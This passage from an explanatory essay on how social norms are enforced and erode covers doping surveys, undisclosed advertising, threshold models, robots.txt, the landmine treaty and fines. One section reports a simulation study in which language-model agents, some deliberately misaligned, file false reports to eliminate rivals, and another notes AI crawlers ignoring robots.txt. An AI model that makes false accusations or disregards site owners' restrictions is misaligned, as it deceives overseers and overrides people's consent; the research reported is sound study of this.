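Influencers may not gain much by hiding a sponsor. Some studies find that a disclosure label reduces trust or loses them followers, while others find that it increases engagement for certain influencers. MediaCat's *Disclosure doesn’t damage social media ads* reports a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found no significant effect overall. If that is right, many influencers could comply without losing much. They may hide sponsors out of habit, or because they believe a label would hurt them and see few rivals using one.

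### Doping

Doping has the most elaborate enforcement of the three. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) maintains a worldwide code and publishes a new list of prohibited substances and methods every year. National agencies and sports federations test athletes' blood and urine, and the standard ban for a deliberate first offence is four years. Athletes are responsible for whatever a test finds in their bodies, although they can get a shorter ban by showing they were not at fault. They can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

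Testing is intrusive as well. American athletes in the highest-risk group must name an hour each day of the year when testers can find them, according to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024). Even so, only 1–2% of the samples that WADA oversees test positive each year, so either few athletes dope or the tests miss most of those who do.

Asking athletes directly is unlikely to settle the matter, since a truthful answer could end a career. Researchers have therefore used the randomised-response method, which hides what each person's answer means. Suppose that 300 athletes each think of someone whose birthday they know. If the birthday falls on one of the first ten days of a month, as about a third do, the athlete says whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete says whether he or she has doped in the past year. Nobody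 else knows which question the athletes are answering, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate them.

Now suppose that 90 of the 300 answer "yes". About 100 of them had the birthday question, and about half of those, or 50, would have said "yes" to it. That leaves 40 "yes" answers from the 200 who had the doping question, so the estimated rate of doping is 20%. In general,

*d* = (*y* − ½(1 − *r*)) / *r*

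where *d* is the share who doped, *y* the share who answered "yes", and *r* the chance of getting the doping question.

Ulrich, Pope and colleagues used this method at two events in 2011 for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*. They surveyed 1,203 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. About 93% of the athletes they approached agreed to take part.

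| Event | Estimated doping in the past year | Range (95% confidence) | Positive tests at the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 39.4–47.9% | 2 of 440 (0.5%) |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% | 52.4–61.8% | 24 of 670 (3.6%) |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure of testing, because the survey covered a whole year and a test can only find what is detectable on the day. Hasty answers are a more serious problem. Athletes had to press "yes" twice just to begin the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. If about a fifth of athletes had pressed "yes" regardless of the question, the formula above would have turned a true rate of 21% at the World Championships into an estimate of 44%. Ulrich and colleagues found that the fastest respondents produced higher estimates. Leaving out the fastest 30% or more lowered the figures to 30–31% and 45–49%, which they treat as minimums.

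### What the critics dispute

Andrea Petróczi, one of the original authors, later published much lower estimates from a different survey at the same two events. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) put doping at 21.2% for the World Championships and 10.6% for the Pan-Arab Games. The survey gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so athletes who had not doped should have counted two on average, and any doping should have pushed the overall average above two.

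The actual averages were about 1.8 and 1.9, which taken literally would mean that a negative share of athletes had doped, so some athletes must have given totals that were too low. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes (32% at the World Championships) ignored the question and picked a safe low number at random. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. They assumed instead that athletes left out some true statements, by accident or on purpose, while adding them up in their heads. From the same answers, they obtained minimum doping estimates of 36.7% and 39.9%.

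The data fit both assumptions about equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Ulrich and colleagues note that the counting method put the use of vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements at the Pan-Arab Games at only 8.6%, when other research suggests about 70%. That is a strong reason to distrust the low figures. But Petróczi and colleagues cite a later study in which the two methods agreed about certain supplements, at around 60%, but gave 12.8% and 55.4% for doping, which miscounting doesn't easily explain. They also note that most studies of this kind put doping among elite athletes at no more than 25%. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those studies mostly covered less competitive events.

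The true rate in 2011 could therefore have been anywhere from about a tenth to a half, and nobody has shown what it is today. All the central estimates are still well above the share of positive tests, but Petróczi and colleagues' range for the Pan-Arab Games goes as low as 1.8%, so on their figures the gap there could be due to chance.

### Silence in professional cycling

Teammates and team doctors often know about doping that laboratory tests cannot detect. In professional cycling they kept quiet for years, and riders punished those who spoke out in the same ways that comedians punish joke thieves. During the 1999 Tour de France, the French rider Christophe Bassons wrote newspaper columns about doping. Other riders shunned him, the race leader Lance Armstrong told him to go home, and Bassons left the race. In the 2004 Tour, Armstrong personally chased down Filippo Simeoni, who was no threat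 to his lead but had testified against Armstrong's doctor.

Armstrong also used the law, suing the *Sunday Times* for libel over an article about doping allegations. The newspaper paid £300,000 to settle in 2006. Critics of doping therefore risked losing both friends and money, which riders could avoid by saying nothing.

A formal investigation finally got riders to talk. In 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency published evidence from 26 people, including 15 riders, and stripped Armstrong of his seven Tour titles. Several former teammates who confessed received bans of only six months. The agency could offer a lighter penalty in exchange for the truth, which disapproval could not do. Federal investigators had also already questioned some of these teammates, and lying to those investigators would have been a crime.

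Even insiders may not know how common doping is. In 2015 an independent commission set up by cycling's governing body reported that one respected rider thought 90% of the professional field still doped, while another thought 20% did. Riders who believe the higher figure have less reason to stay clean, whether or not it is true.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let competitors openly use performance-enhancing drugs and paid every competitor (Folsom, 2026, *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*). Some athletes, including the Olympic swimmer Cody Miller, had taken the drugs while training in Abu Dhabi, where a television crew filmed them (Pelshaw, 2026, *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs*).

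Many people objected to the event even though everyone knew the rules and nobody could complain of being cheated by a rival. The Australian Olympic champion Ariarne Titmus said that it made her blood boil, and joked that the swimmers might as well wear fins (Frodyma (2026), in *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games*). Part of the stigma evidently concerns what counts as a real achievement, and openness does not remove that part. Taking part also risked formal punishment, because in 2025 World Aquatics, which governs swimming, adopted a rule allowing it to exclude anyone who competes in or supports an event of this kind.

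Money gave swimmers a reason to join the Enhanced Games despite the stigma. The American Olympic champion Ryan Lochte called the payments life-changing in Frodyma's *Ryan Lochte on Enhanced Games*. Another American, Hunter Armstrong, competed without drugs. He told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, that eight members of the national team, some of them Olympic gold medallists, had asked him how to enter next time. This is weak evidence that the stigma is fading, because Armstrong had been paid to take part and the swimmers who asked may not enter. But it does suggest that some elite swimmers will at least consider defying the stigma if they are paid enough.

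### Who sees the breach, and who suffers from it

When a cow broke a fence in Shasta County, the fence's owner could usually see the cow. In these three cases, the people harmed by a breach often can't see it, and the people who can see it often gain by keeping quiet. A clean athlete badly wants to expose a doped rival but has no access to the rival's doctor. A brand knows whom it paid, but its customers don't. An examiner usually doesn't know who bought an essay, though classmates may.

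Doping has the clearest definition of the three and some of the longest bans, but these have not made up for the large rewards and the many cases that tests miss. Plagiarism in published work is the most exposed to disapproval, because anyone can check the text years later, as happened with Guttenberg's doctoral thesis. Undisclosed advertising is probably the least exposed, since each follower loses too little to investigate.

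| | Plagiarism | Undisclosed advertising | Doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | High for copied text that anyone can compare with its source; low for bought essays | The post is public but the payment is not | Low; tests find only some drugs, and only for a time |
| **Agreed definition** | Mostly agreed for copied text, less so for paraphrase | Agreed for paid posts; German courts differ on unpaid links and tags | Precise, with a list updated every year |
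| **Gain from a breach** | A better grade or time saved; sometimes a degree or a career | Uncertain, as studies disagree on whether labels put followers off | Potentially very large: titles, prize money and contracts |
| **Victim** | Examiners, readers, honest students and the original author | Followers who take an advertisement for honest advice | Clean rivals, and sometimes the athlete's own health |
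| **Enforcer** | Universities, journals and research funders | The FTC in the United States; consumer authorities, rivals and trade associations in Europe | Anti-doping agencies and sports federations, with appeal to arbitration |

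## How do norms break down under competition?

Competition can break down a norm that most people in a trade still support. A business that breaks the norm may be able to undercut its rivals, and each new breach makes the next one less shameful. Norm erosion is the process by which breaches become so common that violators face few consequences. It can speed up abruptly at a tipping point, the share of violators beyond which others start breaking the norm without further pressure.

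### How rivals pass on the pressure

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition explains much of the bad business behaviour that people often blame on greed. He discussed child labour, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial ventures of universities.

Suppose one shoemaker hires children. Its costs fall and it cuts its prices, so its rivals have to cut theirs and earn less. Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct but buy less of it when their income falls, as with most goods. Some owners who used to pay extra to employ only adults will then stop. If margins are already thin, an owner who refuses to hire children may go out of business and leave the market to firms that do. The share of firms employing only adults then falls even if no owner changes their views.

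Only some breaches spread this way. An importer who bribes an official to reduce a tariff saves money, and the official gains too, so neither will report it. Rivals must then find the same saving. But if a business has to bribe an official for a permit it was already entitled to, the bribe raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain. Doping is more like the tariff bribe, since the athlete and the doctor both benefit from silence.

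Shleifer's paper is a short argument from examples and doesn't measure how much of each practice competition caused. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) examines a related excuse, "If I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, intense competition does not change the behavior of profitable suppliers who care about consequences, but it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits.

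### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how one person's breach of a norm can lead to another's. He defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must do something before that person will do it too. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people.

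In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot alone, another will riot if one other person does, a third needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two other rioters instead of one, the first would still break a window, but nobody would follow.

If *r*(*t*) is the share rioting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, then

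*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The crowd settles when the share of people whose thresholds have been met equals the share already rioting, or *F*(*r*) = *r*. A small change in how much thresholds vary can greatly change how many people riot. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100, about 6 people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is slightly higher.

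Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's attitudes from what a group does. Two industries with almost identical managers could end up with opposite standards of conduct.

### Ten firms

The same reasoning applies to stigma. Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten firms would gain 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 from breaking a norm. Compliant firms shun violators, so a violator loses 120 multiplied by the share of firms that comply. While all ten comply, a violator would lose 120, so even the firm that would gain 100 has no reason to break the norm.

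Competition then adds 30 to every gain, so the gains now run from 40 to 130.

| Firms already in breach | What a violator loses | Firms that would gain more than this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 |
| 1 | 108 | 3 |
| 3 | 84 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 |
| 7 | 36 | 10 |

All ten firms end up in breach, although only one would have breached if the others had all complied. In Granovetter's terms, a firm with a gain of *G* has a threshold of 1 − *G*/120. A firm that gains 110 breaches once more than about 8% of firms have done so, while the firm that gains 40 waits until more than two-thirds have. The size of the shock matters a great deal near the tipping point. If competition had added 20 to each gain, no firm would have breached, but an addition of 21 would still have led all ten to breach.

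An expected legal penalty of 20 would have prevented this if it had been in force from the start. The most tempted firm would have risked losing 140 to gain 130. Once all ten firms are breaking the norm, the same penalty has no effect, because the social loss has fallen to zero and even the least tempted firm gains 40. Easing the competition wouldn't restore the norm either, since every firm would still gain at least 10 and lose nothing.

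A penalty of 45 does restore compliance. The firm that gains 40 from violating complies first. A violator now also loses 12 in standing, for a total of 57, so the firm that gains 50 complies too. The number of compliant firms rises to 3, 5, 7, 9 and finally 10. The state could then reduce the penalty to 20 and every compliant firm would still comply, but abolishing it would restart the collapse.

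These results depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|
| The social loss shrinks as more firms breach | If it stays at 120, perhaps because customers impose it, only one firm breaches |
| One firm's breach does not affect what the others would gain | If each breach takes at least 12 off the other firms' gains, only one firm breaches; if it adds to them, the collapse is faster |
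| Gains are evenly spread | A gap can stop the process: if the firms that gain 110 and 120 gained 105 instead, only one firm would breach |
| Firms respond only to breaches that have already happened | Firms that foresee the collapse breach immediately; even with a penalty of 20, all ten might breach because each expects the others to |
| The expected penalty is the same however many firms breach | An agency with a fixed staff catches a smaller share of ten violators than of one, so imposing 45 on all ten is much harder than threatening one with 20 |
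| Firms know how many others comply | Rumours of widespread breach can start a collapse, and hidden breaches can delay one |

### What people privately think

People also misjudge each other's opinions. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, describes a common cause, "preference falsification", which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A manager who dislikes hidden advertising but says nothing at a trade meeting makes the practice look more acceptable to everyone else there.

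Kuran argued that the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone because many people had hidden their dislike of communist rule, so each thought the government had more support than it did. When some protested openly, others found it safer to join them. A business norm can collapse in the same way if firms comply only because they think their rivals believe in it. But private support for a norm may also survive after firms have publicly abandoned it, and revealing that support could then help to restore the norm.

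Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested the effect of correcting mistaken beliefs about a social norm in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed supported women working outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure. In that group, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who were not told. These men had no rivals who would profit from their choice, whereas a firm that gives up a practice may lose business to its competitors even if it knows they privately dislike the practice.

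### Do markets weaken morals?

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech tried to test the effect of competition in the laboratory by asking people to choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been put down, and the researchers kept alive the ones that participants saved. Of the participants who decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 and let their mouse die.

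Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. In these pairs, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The figure was 75.9% in a larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

Breyer and Weimann disputed this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014). They argued that shoppers usually accept or reject a fixed price, so the people who decided alone were in the more typical market. They also pointed out that the share of mice killed hardly differed, at 45.9% for individuals and 47.7% for pairs. Falk and Szech had replied that two people who each have a 45.9% chance of agreeing should both agree only about 21% of the time. Breyer and Weimann answered that one trader can accept less than €10 and leave more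 for a reluctant partner, so the expected figure is higher than 21%.

Their most damaging objection was that the two conditions differed in several ways. People who decided alone chose once, while the pairs bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

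| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no detectable difference, but the number of rounds did. Part of this is because the higher figure includes anyone who accepted a low price even once in ten rounds. Using each person's median price instead lowered the ten-round figures to about 57%, still well above 41%. Many participants gave up the money in some rounds and took it in others. Businesses also face the same temptation repeatedly, and a single lapse may cause harm or encourage a rival.

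Neither of these experiments let people trade without causing harm. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports one, run in Switzerland and China, that did. In the Swiss market, described in an earlier version (Bartling and Weber, 2013), six firms sold to five consumers over 24 rounds. A harmful product cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a third person, while a harmless one cost the firm 10 points. Either product was worth 50 points to a consumer, so purely selfish traders would have bought and sold only the harmful kind.

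Harmless products made up 44% of sales, and this share stayed fairly stable. Buyers paid a premium for them, which grew from 2.7 points in the early rounds to 4.8 in the last. Adding two more firms lowered prices, and the harmless share rose to 54%, though the increase could be due to chance. When buyers had to click a button or pay a point to learn which products did harm, the share was still about 40%.

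This is good evidence that competition does not always destroy a norm. Buyers cared about the victims and could easily find out which products harmed those victims. However, a firm that sold nothing kept its starting points and returned for the next round, so the experiment left out Shleifer's strongest mechanism, in which responsible firms go bankrupt. Buyers can even make responsibility profitable. *Consumer Social Responsibility* (Pigors and Rockenbach, 2015) found that responsible production lowered a monopolist's profit but raised profits for suppliers with competitors, provided they did not charge too much.

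Results in China suggest that local norms matter too. Harmless products had a smaller market share there than in Switzerland. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling said that letting participants discuss the issue beforehand raised the share in both countries, to nearly 50% in China.

*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), the largest test of whether competition makes people behave less morally, ran experiments designed by 45 research teams with a total of 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The details of a market therefore probably matter more than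 whether it is competitive.

### How many people does it take?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many determined violators it takes to bring down a norm, in this case a very simple convention. They paid participants in ten online groups to agree on a name for a person in a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one.

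The confederates failed when they made up less than about 25% of a group and usually won over most of the others when they reached that share. In one case, adding a single person was enough to change the outcome. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with standard economic theory, under which they would need 51%.

The experiment's 25% tipping point is not a reliable guide to when industries will tip. Participants earned money by using the same name as their partner, and neither name was more profitable in itself, whereas a business that breaks a norm often profits even if nobody copies it. In the ten-firm example, one violator was enough. The experiment also shows that a minority can establish a new convention, so committed firms might be able to build a better norm.

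### When competitors enforce the rules

Competition can also give people selfish reasons to punish others. The Italian chefs who were more willing to punish a nearby restaurant had a business reason to do so, and a more self-interested chef might accuse a rival who had done nothing wrong. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found this behaviour in simulations with language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

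The models competed to market products on social media, run chatbot services or catch fish from a shared lake. Each had rules to follow and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, the simulation removed any agent that another agent reported. Half the agents were "bad". In one set of tests, the researchers had created the bad agents by training models on harmful advice or insecure computer code unrelated to these tasks.

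In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these agents filed many false reports, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing an agent that overfished protected everyone's catch. The study doesn't show that fiercer competition makes false reporting more common, since increasing the number of marketing or chatbot agents from 16 to 64 did not noticeably increase it.

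Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. An agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports had a score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Agents with low scores had less influence. But an agent could protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones, so another version made each false report count more than the last. An agent with three true reports and three false ones would score 0.56 under the formula above. If the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the score falls to 0.21. This version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

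These agents are computer programs, so their behaviour is not direct evidence about people, but human organisations face a similar design problem. A trade association that relies on complaints from members needs some way to penalise false accusations.

### Web crawlers and robots.txt

A website owner can use a text file called robots.txt to state which pages automated programs, known as crawlers, may collect. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the idea in 1994. The formal standard, which internet engineers published in 2022, says that the file does not control access, so a crawler can ignore it.

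Major search engines generally followed robots.txt files, which tell crawlers which pages to avoid, for many years. Sites wanted visitors and search engines wanted pages, so both stood to lose if the arrangement failed. AI developers have more to gain from ignoring the files because they need large amounts of text to train models and current pages to answer questions. Their chatbots also often send few visitors back to the sites. Website owners have responded with tighter restrictions. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, owners had closed off more than 28% of the most important, actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. These restrictions also give developers more reason to ignore the files, because a crawler that complies now loses access to more text.

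TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers for access, reported that the share of AI crawlers' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit sells a remedy for the problem, and its customers may not be typical. Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-declared crawlers on a university's websites for 40 days. They found that crawlers were less likely to obey stricter instructions and that AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt.

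Most of the requests TollBit measured still complied, which suggests that the norm is eroding but has not collapsed. The figures could undercount violations, since a crawler can disguise itself as an ordinary browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. Perplexity denied it and said that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling. Stigma is harder to apply if companies disagree about whether such fetching counts as a breach. Many sites have stopped relying on stigma, and in July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

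### The landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, whose victims are mostly civilians. It is binding in international law, but no court or agency fines a state that breaks it, so it depends heavily on stigma. More than 160 states have joined, but Russia, China and the United States have not.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which has used mines extensively since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine said it was suspending its membership, although the convention doesn't provide for suspension.

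The pressure came from Russia, which had never accepted the norm. Its invasion of Ukraine raised the military value of mines to its neighbours, much as competition added 30 to each firm's gain. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal together in March, so each state probably faced less criticism than it would have alone. Finland announced its plan two weeks later. All five states were responding to the same threat and might have left even if none of the others had, so this may not have been a cascade, although it looks like one.

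They also left openly, giving the six months' notice that the convention requires. Open withdrawal avoids the charge of cheating, but it can still weaken a norm by making the forbidden conduct look respectable. Some AI companies have likewise pointed to their rivals when loosening safety pledges.

Norway borders Russia too, but it stayed in the convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma against mines elsewhere. About 160 states remain members, so the norm has not collapsed.

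### Why some norms survive

Competition is probably less dangerous to a norm when the victim of a breach is a competitor who can see it. Comedians compete intensely for audiences and bookings, yet their norm against joke theft has lasted for decades. A stolen joke hurts a rival who can recognise it and complain, as a business can when an official demands a bribe for its permit. An unlabelled advertisement is more like a bribe to lower a tariff, because the brand and the influencer both gain and neither wants to report it.

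Norms also hold up better when firms have spare profit. Shleifer thought that protests could persuade Nike not to use child labour, because its brand lets it charge high prices, but that they would rarely work on a firm that could barely cover its costs. He expected government regulation to have difficulty overcoming the same pressure, especially where the state is weak. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people with more money will pay more for ethical conduct. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for this in a laboratory market, where raising consumers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. However, their result concerns buyers, and a company with thin margins may fail before its customers become richer.

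A norm is also less likely to break down if some people will follow it whatever others do. In the ten-firm example, the collapse would never have started if the firm with the most to gain from breaking the norm had refused on principle. If the three firms with the least to gain had refused instead, the other seven would still have broken it.

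## Does adding a law strengthen a norm or weaken it?

A law usually strengthens a norm when most people already accept the norm and see the penalty as condemnation. It can weaken the norm when the penalty looks like a fee, or when the law demands much more than people think is right. In the first section's inequality, a new penalty can also change the social loss and guilt, and that change can be larger than the penalty itself.

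### How a law can support a norm

A law can strengthen a norm by showing people what society condemns. When the British government introduced lockdown rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of people who thought most others approved of such measures rose substantially. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, cite a study that linked people's reduced movement to this change in beliefs rather than to the rules, which the police enforced only weakly. They also cite experiments in which stigma jumped as soon as conduct crossed a legal threshold, such as a speed limit.

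A law can also make a breach of the norm more likely to come to light. A court judgment gives customers a reliable account of a breach they could not have seen for themselves, such as a hidden payment to an influencer.

Finally, a law can assure people who comply that their rivals must comply too. In the previous section's example, a penalty that stopped the first firm would have kept the other nine compliant. This is one reason a company might welcome an AI statute that binds its competitors.

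Even a weak penalty can provide this assurance. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) ran a game in which players could contribute to a shared fund or keep their money. A penalty too small to deter a selfish player had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose when the players voted for it themselves. The votes led players to expect larger contributions from one another.

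### A fine for late parents

Crowding out occurs when a price or penalty on conduct weakens the moral or social motives that guide it. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where teachers had to stay behind if parents came late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and dropped them without explanation after twelve weeks.

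| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The study's title suggests one explanation. Parents who used to feel bad about keeping a teacher waiting may have come to see the extra time as a service they could buy cheaply, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

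The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they came late, which requires no change in their morals. The contract did not state a penalty for lateness, so some parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. They still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why lateness stayed high. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise this explanation. It implies that a small penalty does less damage when people know that a harsher one could follow.

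Some critics doubt the data. According to extracts in the blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes Nick Brown, who found it suspicious that the number of children at each centre apparently never changed in 20 weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which may be the number of children registered.

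Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Their short draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reports that lateness again rose with the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. That fits the second explanation slightly better, since those parents presumably felt less guilt to begin with. The repeat makes the result more credible, but the same two researchers ran it.

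Fines had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pickups at the town's 32 municipal centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced fines. The town had consulted parents and emphasised the trouble that lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

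The town made all these changes at once and in every centre, so we can't tell from the figures which of them mattered, or whether something else was the cause. The norm was also much stronger in Asnières to begin with. Parents there were late for about 0.6% of pickups, compared with roughly 5% in the Haifa centres that introduced the fine.

### What a breach reveals

Bénabou and Tirole offer a way to work out when a penalty will add to social pressure. In their model, people differ in how public-spirited they are. Nobody can observe this directly, so observers judge people by whether they comply. The social incentive to comply is

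Δ = *μ* × (*E*⁺ − *E*⁻)

where *E*⁺ is the average public spirit of people who comply, *E*⁻ is the average for people who don't, and *μ* reflects how visible the conduct is and how much people care about esteem. Δ does the same job as *q* × *S* in the earlier inequality. In a simple version, a person complies when

*v* + *y* + Δ ≥ *c*

where *v* is that person's own public spirit, *y* the expected penalty for a breach and *c* the cost of complying.

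Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten managers have public-spirit scores of 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40. Complying costs each of them 35, and *μ* is 1.

| Managers who comply | Average score of compliers | Average score of violators | Social incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one who scores 40 | 40 | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| The three who score 30 or more | 33.3 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| The seven who score 20 or more | 25.7 | 6.7 | 19.0 |
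| The nine who score 10 or more | 22.2 | 0 | 22.2 |

Without a law, seven managers comply. Those who score 20 gain 20 from acting on their principles and 19 in esteem, and the total of 39 is more than the cost of 35. Those who score 10 would gain only 29, so they break the norm.

Now a law adds an expected penalty of 7. The two managers who score 10 reach 36 and start to comply, which leaves only the manager who scores 0 in breach. A breach is therefore a worse sign about a manager than it was before, but compliance is also a weaker sign in a manager's favor, because some now comply only to avoid the penalty. The violators' average has fallen by 6.7 and the compliers' by only 3.5, so social pressure has risen from 19 to 22.2. The state could then cut the penalty to 3 and all nine compliers would continue to comply.

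The effect reverses when few people comply at first. If a law raises the number of compliers from one to three, the social incentive falls from 22.2 to 19, because complying no longer makes someone look exceptional. Bénabou and Tirole show that social pressure is typically weakest when compliance and noncompliance are both common, and conclude that material incentives should be strongest in that case.

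In this basic model, a penalty can weaken social pressure but never by enough to reduce compliance, so the model cannot explain what happened in Haifa. Bénabou and Tirole therefore add a second effect. Lawmakers may know things the public does not, and people try to infer them from the penalty. People may take a heavy penalty as a sign that many others are breaking the rule, or that the conduct does serious harm. If penalties are costly to impose, lawmakers should set milder ones than they otherwise would when they know that most people behave well, and tougher ones when they know that the harm is serious.

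Some experimental evidence supports the first of these inferences. Roberto Galbiati, Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele (2013) had pairs of players choose how much effort to put into a joint task. When a third party who had seen the previous round introduced sanctions, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. When the experimenters imposed the same sanctions without knowing how the previous round had gone, effort rose.

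### Can catching more offenders dilute stigma?

Catching more offenders normally strengthens both the legal and the social deterrent. But *The Economics of Stigma* (Harel and Klement, 2007) argues that it can also make each conviction less shameful. Stigma hurts known offenders because other people refuse to deal with them, and refusing becomes harder as known offenders become more common.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 to vet each supplier and would lose 20 by dealing with one that has a criminal record. If a share *k* of suppliers have records, the buyer must vet an average of 1/(1 − *k*) more suppliers to find one without a record. The buyer turns an offender away when *k* is 5%, because finding a replacement costs about 10.5, but accepts the offender when *k* is 60%, because finding a replacement would cost 25.

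This theoretical argument assumes that better detection does not deter most offenders. If it does deter them, few will acquire a record and the stigma will remain strong. Better detection also makes a clean record more informative, which helps offset the dilution of stigma. Dilution seems most likely where breaches are already very common. For example, if the FTC had caught most of the influencers who hid their sponsors on Twitter, brands would have had trouble finding anyone without a record.

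### When the law goes further than the norm

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson explained in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017) how a strict law can lose the help of private informants. In their model, people meet in random pairs and prefer partners who behave much as they do. A law sets an upper limit on some harmful behaviour. Lawbreakers don't report their partners, but people who obey the law have a reason to report a partner who breaks it, because the authorities will then force that partner's behaviour down to the limit.

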